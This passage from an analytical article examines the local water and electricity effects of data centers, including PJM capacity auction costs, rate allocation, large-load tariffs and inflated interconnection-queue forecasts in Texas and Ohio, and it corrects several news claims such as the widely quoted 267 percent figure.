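It matters who pays up front for water system improvements, and companies often do. Microsoft agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia, to secure about 0.64 million gallons a day. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water systems near its Louisiana sites. Masley lists more examples, and he is right that a town can end up better off. He concedes one exception in Newton County, Georgia, where plans for a second Meta campus were one of several reasons household bills rose.

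Even when there is money for new water supply, it can't always be delivered in time. Lebanon, Indiana, has promised a Meta data center 8 million gallons a day, about a third of the new supply for the surrounding industrial district, but the full amount isn't due until 2031. In Botetourt County, Virginia, the local agreement says that raising Google's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day "will limit the water supply available" to other places and impair their development.

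### Where the national story misleads, and in which direction

Google's largest water user in the United States is its site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, which consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to WIRED. That was about 5 percent of all the water consumed on site by US data centers. It was also more than the 2 million gallons a day that WIRED gives as the upper end for a golf course, and about 25 times the average implied by Masley's golf total. The city has to deliver more water than the site consumes. If the site evaporates 78 percent of its water, the average for what appears to be Google's US fleet, it took in about 3.5 million gallons a day. That would supply 40,000 people at Webster's rate of use. Council Bluffs has about 62,000 people, so a national percentage badly understates how much the site matters locally. Google did pay for an expanded treatment plant there.

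The Dalles, on the dry side of Oregon's Cascade Mountains, is the clearest case from a water-short region. Google used nearly 550 million gallons there in 2025, an average of 1.5 million gallons a day. With the measured peaking factor of 2.2, its heaviest day would be about 3.3 million gallons, a third of the 10 million gallons a day that Fortune reported the city had available. Residents here also can learn almost nothing about local demand from the national share.

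In Loudoun County, the yearly figure understates data centers' share of peak demand, but by less. Data centers there withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their heaviest day in 2024. The whole drinking water system's measured peak was 41 million gallons, according to a 2022 figure. Those numbers imply a 27 percent share, but the data center number includes recycled wastewater, so their share of drinking water is lower. It is probably still above the 10 percent that Masley gives for ordinary use. Many Loudoun sites already use dry cooling. Han and colleagues estimate that if all of them switched to evaporative cooling, they would need 20 to 50 million gallons a day, when the utility had less than 30 million to spare.

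Coverage of Texas has erred more often in the other direction. Several outlets reported that San Antonio data centers used 463 million gallons over two years while residents were told to take shorter showers. Masley answered that this was 0.005 percent of Texas's water use, which is a poor comparison because the water came from one city. But the headline was still misleading, because the total works out to about 634,000 gallons a day, or what some 2,100 households use at 300 gallons each, in a city of about 1.5 million people. Even if summer use were six times the average, it would equal the use of about 13,000 households. The stories didn't give monthly figures, which would show how much the data centers added to demand during the drought.

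Newsweek reported a projection that Texas data centers would use 49 billion gallons of water in 2025, "primarily for cooling". Han and colleagues estimate that all U.S. data centers together withdrew 30 to 38 billion gallons for on-site use that year. The Texas figure therefore almost certainly includes water used by power plants or is based on a greatly inflated rate of water use. Masley noted that it was about 1.1 percent of the state's total water use but didn't question the figure.

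The fear that data centers are draining the desert around Phoenix also looks overstated. Masley cites an estimate by Circle of Blue, a nonprofit that reports on water, that all of Arizona's data centers used 905 million gallons in 2025. That is 0.12 percent of Maricopa County's annual water use, compared with nearly 4 percent for the county's golf courses. The estimate may be low. Researchers have measured monthly peaks above 9 liters per kilowatt-hour at data centers in Arizona. At a yearly average of 6 liters, a single 34.5 MW site running at half load would use about 240 million gallons a year. But the statewide total could triple and still be well under 1 percent of the county's water use. Data centers could still strain individual suburbs, since each has its own supply and treatment plant.

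A data center that barely affects one community's water supply can seriously strain another's. A social media post warned about a site near El Paso that would use 7.2 million gallons a year, which Masley puts at 0.02 percent of the city's water. That is almost the same yearly volume as at the Wisconsin site. If the El Paso site also needed 0.7 million gallons on its worst day, it would take about 0.7 percent of what the city uses on an average day, but the same request would use up most of the spare capacity in a town like Webster. This supports the view of Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, who told WIRED that people tend to exaggerate computing's environmental impact, but that nobody can say in advance that water is never an issue. He thinks each proposal has to be judged on the facility's design and location. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told the magazine that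 there was no nationwide crisis in the near term, but that AI data centers would be a big problem in places already short of water.

When a water utility can't meet peak demand, the developer may switch to dry cooling. Public debate then no longer covers the site's water use, but dry cooling needs extra electricity on the hot afternoons when the power grid is under most strain. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling at a 100 MW site needs about 30 MW less peak power capacity than dry cooling. Building that much generation would cost roughly $37 million to $71 million, compared with $12.5 million to $62.5 million for the water capacity, so a town that refuses the water may be passing a similar cost to the power company.

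## Electricity bills: news claims and rate records

Dry cooling moves part of a data center's burden from the water utility to the power company, which passes its costs on to households through their bills. A typical bill covers four main things, plus taxes and state programs. *Energy* is the cost of fueling and running power plants. *Generating capacity* is the cost of keeping enough plants ready for the hour of highest demand. *Transmission* is the cost of high-voltage lines, and *distribution* is the cost of local poles, wires and transformers. Energy and capacity form the "supply" part of the bill. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), a PolitiFact fact check, cites an estimate by the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham that supply makes up 30 to 50 percent of the total.

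In some states, one regulated utility owns both the power plants and the wires and recovers their cost through its rates. Elsewhere, utilities buy power in a wholesale market, where the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and the last offer it needs sets the price for all of them. A large new buyer in such a market can raise the price of the electricity households already buy, even if it pays for every kilowatt-hour it uses. Some regions also hold capacity auctions. Texas does not, so bills there have no capacity charge, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm.

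### How a regulator divides the costs

State utility commissions set rates in proceedings called rate cases. The commission first decides how much the utility may collect in a year to cover its operating expenses and earn a permitted return on the value of its plants and lines. It then divides that sum among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users.

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for dividing electricity costs among customer classes. Analysts sort the costs into generation, transmission, distribution and customer service, then identify what drives each one. Fuel costs depend on how much energy a class uses. The cost of power plants and big lines often depends on a class's demand in the hour when the whole system peaks. The cost of local wires tends to depend on each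 class's own highest demand, and metering and billing costs depend on the number of customers.

Suppose a utility has $600 million a year in fixed costs and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, so it needs to charge 6.0 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a new data center buys 2 TWh a year and adds $60 million to the annual fixed costs, the utility spreads $660 million over 12 TWh and the rate falls to 5.5 cents. If the data center adds $200 million, the rate rises to 6.7 cents. The rate stays the same if it adds $120 million, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate.

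Those rates assume that everyone pays the same amount per kilowatt-hour. A data center runs day and night, so it might buy a sixth of the electricity but cause only a tenth of the peak demand. Here is what the other customers would pay, in cents per kilowatt-hour, under three ways of dividing the costs:

| Added fixed cost | All costs split by energy used | All costs split by share of the peak | Newcomer pays the added cost and nothing else |
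|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| $200 million | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

The choice of method changes the rate by as much as 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour here, or $10.80 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. If a commission set the shares before the data center grew, households may pay too much until the next rate case, so Beer and colleagues recommend updating the shares regularly. They work for the consultancy E3. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their report and reviewed it before publication.

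### The 267 percent figure

The best-known number on data centers and bills is 267 percent, the largest rise in wholesale electricity prices that Bloomberg found near data centers between April 2020 and April 2025. Its analysis, published on September 29, 2025, as "AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring", used price data from Grid Status, an energy data firm, for individual points on the grid, called nodes. According to Gadget Review's *Subsidizing the Trillionaires*, the sample covered 25,000 nodes, and 70 percent of the increases were within 50 miles of major data center activity.

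The 267 percent figure is the largest increase at any node in the sample, and it measures what utilities pay for energy, not households' total bills. By Gillingham's range, supply now makes up 30 to 50 percent of a bill. If a household's entire supply cost had risen by 267 percent and its other charges had not changed, its total bill would have risen by roughly 28 to 57 percent.

The comparison also starts from an unusually low point. April 2020 was the first full month of the pandemic lockdowns, when offices were empty and natural gas was cheap, so prices would have risen by 2025 even without new data centers. The 50-mile radius is generous, since data centers cluster around large cities. The 70 percent figure means little without knowing how many nodes with no increase were also within 50 miles.

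The effect looks much smaller when there is a control group. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University survey of published research, cites a comparison of areas near data centers with areas more than 150 miles away. Local wholesale prices were up to 20 percent higher near data centers. Google's charitable arm supported the survey.

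Bloomberg's headline already mentioned bills, and other outlets went further. Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) called Bloomberg's wholesale figure "power costs". Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Skyrocketing Regular People's Energy Bills* correctly called it wholesale in the text, but its headline was about household bills. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that people living near a large data center had seen their electricity bills go up "by as much as 267%" in five years. McCullough rated this Mostly False. When he asked for the source, Warren's office pointed him to stories by CBS News and Fortune that had made the same mistake.

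Warren gave the wrong number, but she was right that prices had risen in her part of the country. Average residential electricity prices rose 94 percent in Washington, D.C., and 74 percent in Maryland between March 2021 and March 2026, compared with 42 percent nationally. But they also rose 73 percent in Maine, which has hardly any data centers.

### States with more demand and smaller increases

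Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a federally funded research center, compared growth in electricity use with retail prices in each state from 2019 to 2024. States where demand grew fastest generally had smaller price increases, or price declines after inflation. According to Beer and colleagues, the economic consultancy Bates White similarly found that Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in demand and the smallest rate increases, while California and New York had the largest rate increases and falling demand.

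In *Data centers & electricity*, Masley builds on the LBNL work to argue that data centers had not raised the national average household bill as of 2025. He notes that residential rates in Virginia, where data centers use a larger share of the electricity than in any other state, rose 28.1 percent from 2020 to 2025, compared with 35 percent nationally. Of the 15 states where data centers use the most power, 11 had below-average increases.

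This is good evidence against the idea that data centers explain the national increase, but weaker evidence that they lower anyone's bill. Masley himself points out that electricity is 30 to 60 percent of a data center's operating costs, so developers look for cheap grids with spare capacity, and prices there might have risen even less without them. Causation may also be reversed in California, where households with rooftop solar buy less from the utility, which shrinks demand and leaves its fixed costs to other customers. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that this adds as much as 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour there. The LBNL relationship was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked only at residential prices, which most news stories are about.

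Later data are less favorable to data centers. Utility Dive (2026), a trade news site, reported on a 2026 update that the consultancy Brattle prepared for LBNL. US rates rose 2.6 percent after inflation from 2024 to 2025, nearly all of the 3 percent real increase since 2019. Virginia and Texas, often cited as examples of harmless growth, both had real increases in 2025. Beer and colleagues add that LBNL's favorable result did not hold in the mid-Atlantic region, and the July version of LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) separately discusses how the effect of demand growth varies.

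Residential electricity rates have also risen faster than business rates, up 33 percent since 2019 compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial customers, before adjusting for inflation. Regulators may be shifting costs onto households. The gap could also reflect spending on local wires, which make up a larger share of household bills than of factory bills because large users often connect directly to high-voltage lines.

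### What a model of the grid adds

In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled power plants to estimate what prices would have been without data centers, which comparing states can't show. They calculated each fossil-fuel unit's running cost, then had the model meet demand in every region and hour from 2021 to September 2025 with the cheapest units available. They ran the model again without data centers' demand and compared the cost of the last unit running in each case.

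Existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By the third quarter of 2025, that was roughly $0.50 to $2.00 per megawatt-hour, which would add 45 cents to $1.80 to the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours if the utility passed on the full increase. The middle estimate was about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent, for the region that covers most of Virginia and the Carolinas, and about $4 for the Pacific Northwest. It was under $1 in Texas, which has the second-largest concentration of data centers. The economists attributed the smaller increase in Texas to the state's rapid construction of new supply.

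The model relies on a guess about how much of their capacity data centers use, since operators don't publish it, and about a third of the sites don't disclose their capacity. The range from $0.50 to $2.00 mostly reflects that guess. The model also holds power flows between regions at their historical levels, so it may overstate the local effect in places that import power. More importantly for bills, it covers only the cost of running power plants and leaves out new wires and the capacity auctions, where data centers have had their largest measured effect.

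So Masley's conclusion needs a small amendment, because data centers probably had raised the national average by 2025, though by too little to notice on a bill. Consumer Reports' claim that they were a "significant" factor in 2025's 7.1 percent rise in residential prices is hard to support nationally, but it is correct for some states.

### The mid-Atlantic, where the claim holds

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and the District of Columbia. It buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, to cover its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve. PJM pays power plants per megawatt for each day of the delivery year, whether or not they run.

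PJM's capacity auction price was $28.92 per MW-day for 2024/25 and $269.92 for 2025/26, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). For a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, that increase would raise the capacity charge from about $2.60 a month to about $24.60, if its supplier pays the auction price and passes it on.

Monitoring Analytics (2026), the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, recalculated the auctions, leaving existing and forecast data centers out of the demand forecast. Its estimate of what data centers cost everyone is the difference between the actual and recalculated charges. The table's totals for the first two years are calculated from the monitor's percentages.

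| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Over the four auctions, that comes to $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. In the household example, 63 percent of the 2025/26 charge is about $15.50 a month, many times the national effect of data centers on energy prices.

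The falling share doesn't show that the problem is easing, because a price cap negotiated with Pennsylvania's governor has limited what data centers can add to charges since the 2026/27 auction. PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap and got a price of $554.72 per MW-day and about $29.7 billion in charges, according to Power Magazine. The monitor's figures imply charges of about $10.1 billion without data centers, so with no cap data centers would have added closer to $19.6 billion than $6.3 billion.

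Much of the money is for data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for projected sites. If PJM's forecast of data center demand is too high, households will have paid for a predicted shortage that didn't happen.

Some people in the region don't pay the auction price because their utilities supply themselves or have long-term contracts, as the American Public Power Association notes. Businesses and data centers also pay part of the $9.3 billion total, so dividing it among PJM's 67 million residents (about $140 each) overstates what the average person paid.

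Beer and colleagues give data centers less of the blame. They attributed about half of the jump between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growth in demand, primarily from data centers, and half to other changes such as retiring power plants and new market rules. The two estimates measure different things, since Monitoring Analytics removed every data center, including those built years earlier, while E3's analysts divided up one year's increase. Dividing up an increase is also partly arbitrary when supply is tight, because removing either the extra demand or the lost supply might have prevented most of the jump.

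PJM's records do confirm a shortage. For 2027/28, PJM bought 6,517 MW less capacity than it needed to meet its reliability standard, leaving a reserve margin of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to an unprecedented surge in data center load and a slow global supply chain. The New Jersey investigators add that uncertainty about how many data centers will be built, and about PJM's market rules, has discouraged investors from building power plants.

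Reporters and researchers have misreported these auctions in several ways. Colorado Newline's *AI data centers are using more power* said that data centers accounted for "$9 billion, or 174 percent, of increased power costs". The monitor's 174 percent was how much higher capacity charges were with data centers than without them, not a share of the increase. Utility Dive reported that charges for 2027/28 would have been "$9.9 billion, or 38%, higher" without the cap. Adding $9.9 billion to the capped total of $16.4 billion is a 60 percent increase; 38 percent is how much the cap cut from the uncapped total. Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe a jump from $29 to $333 in the summer 2025 auction, but that rise took place over three auctions. They also attribute a shortfall of about 6.6 gigawatts to the 2026/27 auction, but that shortfall was in the next one. The 2026/27 gap was only about 210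 megawatts, according to Utility Dive's account of the monitor's annual report.

### Grid repairs, storms and gas

Many stories about rising bills mention data centers and leave out larger causes. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) warns that no single trend describes US rates and that large increases in a few areas, the Northeast among them, drive the national average. Those areas have their own explanations:

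- In California, wildfire costs take up about 17 percent of what utilities collect, or roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- In Maine, recovery from the winter storms of 2024 costs the average household customer of Central Maine Power about $20 a month. That is more than the $15.50 in the PJM example, in a state where nobody can blame data centers.
- In Florida, prices rose by 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour after the 2024 hurricanes.

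All three come from Rivera Rivota and colleagues, who also report that annual investment in local distribution systems rose 160 percent between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. Most of the money went into replacing and strengthening old equipment. Key grid equipment, including some needed for this work, is in short supply. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes part of the shortage to proposed data centers. The shortage could raise costs for households even in states with no data centers.

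Natural gas prices affect electricity bills because gas plants produce 43 percent of US electricity and often set the wholesale price. Fuel and purchased power made up about half of the rise in utilities' expenses from 2019 to 2023, a period when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices. Kay and colleagues found that data centers raised wholesale prices most in the summer of 2022, by $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour, because the extra plants needed to supply them were burning expensive gas.

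Utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. These totals are what utilities want to spend, and regulators may approve less. They combine the cost of storm repairs and replacing old transformers with the cost of new lines for data centers, so a reader would have to open each rate case to separate them.

Elsewhere, large new users have arrived without raising rates. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* reports that Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota all took on large industrial and data center demand while their electricity prices fell in real terms. Cheap wind and solar power met the new demand, and the new customers shared the fixed costs, as in the 5.5-cent example. The same analysts found prices rising broadly in early 2026, especially in PJM's territory and the Southeast.

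News stories about forecasts for Virginia can put the worst case in the headline. The often-quoted 25 percent rise is the top of a range whose middle estimate is 7 percent, as AEI's *Data Centers Make Easy Targets for Rising Energy Bills* pointed out. McCullough cites another study that forecasts an increase of up to 70 percent over a decade if nobody invests in new generation or transmission.

### Special rates for large users

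Utilities and regulators have responded with special rates, known as large-load tariffs, meant to keep households from paying for data centers. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from the last two years. These tariffs commonly require a contract of more than ten years, a fee for leaving early, an upfront payment for construction and a minimum monthly payment.

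The minimum payment protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it reserved. In the earlier example, suppose the utility spent the extra $200 million a year and the data center then bought 1 TWh instead of 2. The utility would have to collect $800 million from sales of 11 TWh, so everyone's rate would be 7.3 cents instead of 6.7. Requiring the data center to pay for most of what it reserved would avoid much of that increase.

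Georgia's regulators have strengthened their rules on contract length and minimum bills, and Missouri adopted its rules before most of the growth arrived. Delaware has paused new connections above 25 MW while it writes a tariff. Oregon law requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. States set retail rates, as Oregon's law shows, so Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes data centers, goes too far when it says federal law gives states no discretion to charge data centers higher rates. Federal regulators do control wholesale prices and interstate transmission, where many of the disputed costs arise.

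Beer and colleagues conclude from 11 studies that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. In Virginia, E3's work for the legislature's audit commission found no past or present shift of costs onto households or small businesses. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers served by four utilities in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, found that a typical 100 MW site paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. For a utility with a million customers, that would be $3.40 per customer for the year.

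These findings are some evidence, but the consultants acknowledge their limits. Most of the studies cover past years, and many show correlations rather than causes. Because 30 of the 38 tariffs date from 2025 or 2026, hardly any has yet been tested by a data center closing early or failing to reach its promised size. The industry also funded the review, which is another reason to seek independent confirmation.

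Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite evidence on the other side. According to one analysis, customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers. A utility can classify a new line as a general reliability upgrade and recover the cost from all customers, even when one customer prompted it. Data centers pay transmission charges too, so the $4.3 billion isn't all a subsidy from households. But the tariff's upfront payment often covers only the direct connection, not upgrades farther up the system.

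No retail tariff can undo a data center's effect on a regional capacity auction. A data center in PJM could cover everything its utility spends on it and still raise the capacity price for a household two states away. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House on March 4, 2026, to protect consumers from such increases, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants large users to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts, so that they, rather than everyone else, would pay for an overestimate of their demand.

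Some of the most useful records are also closed to the public. Many data centers buy power under special contracts with individually negotiated prices, often at a discount, and nondisclosure agreements keep the terms from consumer advocates. In the 12 TWh example, a newcomer that costs $60 million to serve and pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour brings in $80 million, which lowers everyone else's rate to 5.8 cents. If it costs $200 million to serve and pays the same 4 cents, everyone else pays 7.2 cents. An outsider can't tell which has happened without the contract and the utility's cost study. There is no evidence of a subsidy partly because so few people are allowed to see these records.

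## Forecasts of data center electricity demand

Most of the cost that data centers added to PJM's 2027/28 capacity auction was for sites not yet built. Grid planners have to estimate years ahead how many of those sites will open and how much power they will draw, and the water projections for 2030 depend on the same estimates. The planners start from utilities' interconnection queues, which list developers' requests to connect large sites. Reporters often quote a queue's total, which is the largest number available and the least reliable.

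### From a request to a meter reading

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, sorts its queue by how far each request has got. By April 2026 large users had asked for 445.8 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) by 2033, according to ERCOT (2026):

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
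| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The queue also includes factories, cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas sites, though most of its recent growth comes from data centers.

Data centers end up using less power than developers request for several reasons. Some developers never secure the land, the money or a tenant. ERCOT may approve only part of a request and move the rest back to the first row. A developer who does sign a contract reserves enough power for all the planned equipment plus a margin, and may take years to fill the building. Even a full building seldom draws its maximum power. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from LBNL, assumes that in 2030 AI servers will use 80 percent of their computing capability when training models but only 20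 percent when answering users.

ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that large users had approval to switch on 8,876 MW, but their combined demand that February peaked at 3,846 MW, or 43 percent of the approved amount. (The slides say February 2025, apparently a mistake in a presentation from February 2026.) Some of the approved sites hadn't opened. The 5.9 GW in the table is higher because ERCOT adds up each site's highest demand on record, whenever it occurred.

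Duplicate requests inflate the queue figures at the top of the table. If a developer plans one 300 MW data center and requests power for it from four utilities while deciding where to build, the four queues show a total of 1,200 MW. If the developer builds it and runs it at 75 percent of capacity, it draws 225 MW on average, less than a fifth of the queue total. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as apparent "phantom" loads from large technology companies considering several sites. Outsiders can't count the duplicates because ERCOT doesn't publish detailed information on individual sites (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

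### How Texas discounts its forecast

A 2023 Texas law requires regulators to consider demand from customers who haven't signed a connection agreement. Under the rules that followed, a letter from a utility officer vouching for the project is enough. In one year, utilities' forecast of data center growth by 2030 rose from 29,614 MW to 77,965 MW, mostly because of such letters, according to *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), which was presented to ERCOT's board.

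The three executives also compared older requests with the results. Data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8 percent of the power they had requested. Large users of all kinds opened about 220 days late on average. By February 2025, 55.4 percent of the demand that officer letters had promised for 2024 was in service.

ERCOT used these percentages to discount the loads that utilities reported. Under the method ERCOT (2025) set out for transmission planning, a 100 MW data center backed only by an officer letter counts as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498, or about 28 MW. Utilities had reported a total Texas load of 208 GW for 2030, and ERCOT's adjusted forecast was 138 GW. Ascend, a consultancy, estimated 120 GW, according to Utility Dive.

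The 28 MW could be too low. Some of the officer-letter projects that fell short were presumably data centers, so multiplying the two percentages may count the same shortfall twice. Data centers that opened in 2024 may also still have been filling up when ERCOT took its readings. But ERCOT was even more skeptical when budgeting its own income from the fee it charges per unit of energy. It counted only 20 percent of the energy from officer-letter projects and assumed they would open a year late.

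The undiscounted forecast that Texas utilities supplied in spring 2026 proved too high within months. It implied a peak of about 112,000 MW that summer, while ERCOT expected 90,500 to 98,000 MW, Utility Dive reported. Texas set a new record in July, but ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) put 200 GW of proposed projects at more than twice the record, which means the record was below 100,000 MW. The utilities' figure was therefore at least 12 percent too high. The same forecast reached 367,790 MW in 2032. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) asked regulators to let it lower the forecast, either by applying past success rates or by counting only the projects that passed a new screening.

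### What happened when requests cost money

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had stopped taking new data center connections because 50 customers wanted 30 GW. The state utility commission, PUCO (2025), ordered a special rate for data centers that July. Developers in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay an estimated $10,000 to $100,000 for it, according to the law firm Vorys. Anyone who missed a deadline moved to the end of the queue. Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff* reports that customers who sign must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

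By September 2025, developers had paid for studies covering 13.0 GW of AEP Ohio's 38 GW queue, according to a filing by its parent company, AEP (2025). By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

The company presents this as proof that the rate scared off speculators. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the 30 GW was inflated from the start (Evans, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*). Both can be true, since a queue that costs nothing to join will be inflated. Part of the drop may also come from a shortage of transmission capacity, which AEP told PJM was keeping customers from signing.

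The 5.6 GW figure covers only contracts signed under the new rate, but it is also easy to misread as the total that data centers will need in AEP Ohio's territory. All of the utility's data center contracts total nearly 18 GW, and peak demand from all its Ohio customers has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years.

The filings matter outside Ohio because PJM uses them in the forecasts behind its capacity auctions. In September 2025 AEP multiplied the 13.0 GW covered by paid studies by the 85 percent minimum and submitted 11.1 GW to PJM. The same calculation for the contracts signed five months later gives 4.8 GW. AEP expected the demand to start arriving in 2031, so later contracts could make up some of the difference.

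Texas set its own conditions for Batch Zero, the first group of large users that ERCOT will study together. A project needed an existing engineering study and, by July 10, 2026, a computer model of the site's electrical behavior. Most projects also had to post security of $50,000 per MW by July 24 (Soos, 2026, *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*). Our developer with a 300 MW project would have to put up $15 million, or $60 million to keep four copies of the project in the Texas queue.

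| | Requests | After a first screen | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 30–38 GW | 13.0 GW (paid for a study) | 5.6 GW (signed) |
| ERCOT | about 500 GW | – | 205 GW (eligible for Batch Zero) |
| Oncor, a Texas utility | 298 GW | 127 GW (in its forecast to ERCOT) | 44 GW (qualified for Batch Zero) |

The drop in Texas is weaker evidence of speculation than the drop in Ohio. According to ERCOT (2026), 274 GW were removed because the projects had no qualifying study, and another 20 GW because nobody submitted the model. The projects without a study may just have been new. Utility Dive reported Oncor's figures from an earnings call, in which the company said requests were still rising.

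Even 205 GW is implausible in the near term. If those projects drew half the power they requested, as the 2022–2024 data centers did, Texas would need a second grid roughly the size of its present one. By comparison, developers added about 27 GW of new plants in five years during the gas boom of the early 2000s. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center requests in August, and ERCOT gave projects only conditional places in Batch Zero in September. ERCOT was aiming to file its audit report on December 10, 2026, Utility Dive reported.

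### National and world forecasts

The Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) *Powering Intelligence 2026* bases its scenarios on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. EPRI estimates that US data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. The low scenario assumes that developers finish most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

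Smith and colleagues forecast demand without using the queues. They estimate how many servers manufacturers will ship, how long each will last and how much power it will draw, then add cooling and other overhead. Their central figure for 2030 is 649 TWh, about 11.8 percent of US electricity, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how busy AI servers will be. If servers handling user requests are busier and draw more power when idle than the central case assumes, the 2030 total rises by 133 TWh to 782 TWh. That increase is more than two thirds of what all US data centers used in 2024. The model doesn't account for whether the grid can supply the equipment.

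These forecasts have missed in both directions. LBNL's new figure for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the low end of its previous report's estimates, mainly because manufacturers shipped fewer AI chips than earlier data had indicated. EPRI raised its range for 2030 by 60 percent over its 2024 scenarios.

Annual totals are also useful for checking queues. A national total of 649 TWh a year is an average draw of 74 GW, and in April the Texas queue alone was six times that.

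In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from about 415 TWh in 2024. Masanet cites a projection that data centers will use 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1.7 percent in 2025. The agency expected growth of about 530 TWh worldwide from 2024 to 2030, while Smith and colleagues at LBNL expect growth of 457 TWh over the same period in the United States alone. Unless nearly all of that growth is in the United States, at least one of the two forecasts is far off.

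### "As much power as a city"

When news stories convert megawatts into homes, the result depends on how much power they assume each home uses. The Texas Tribune reported that a data center in Abilene planned to get up to 1,200 MW, enough for roughly a third of Houston's households. Houston has about 900,000 households, so that works out to about 4 kilowatts each, which is reasonable for a Texas home on a hot afternoon. EPRI equates 1,000 MW with 800,000 homes, or 1.25 kilowatts each, which is a home's average use over the year. At that rate, 1,200 MW could power 960,000 homes, more than all of Houston's households.

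The peak comparison suits questions about power plants and lines, and the average comparison suits questions about energy used over a year. Both assume that the site draws its full 1,200 MW. At 75 percent, the average comparison falls to 720,000 homes. The Abilene project also plans to generate some of its power on site, so the grid would supply less than the headline number.

Translating a number of homes into a city adds another error, because a city's offices, shops and factories also use electricity. EPRI describes 800,000 homes as roughly a large city, and they would house about 2 million people. LBNL's figures imply that the United States uses about 4,100 TWh a year for all purposes, or 12,000 kilowatt-hours per person. A site drawing 1,000 MW nonstop therefore uses as much electricity as about 730,000 people do on average. That is still a large city, but little more than a third of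 the size the homes comparison suggests.

Comparisons based on queues are worse. E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* compared requests with actual use when it put AEP Ohio's 30 GW queue at roughly three times New York City's peak demand, though it also reported how far the queue had shrunk. The contracts signed by February come to a little over half of the city's peak. EPRI advises readers to treat announced capacity as a "pipeline indicator", not a forecast of near-term peak demand.

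### Building too much or too little

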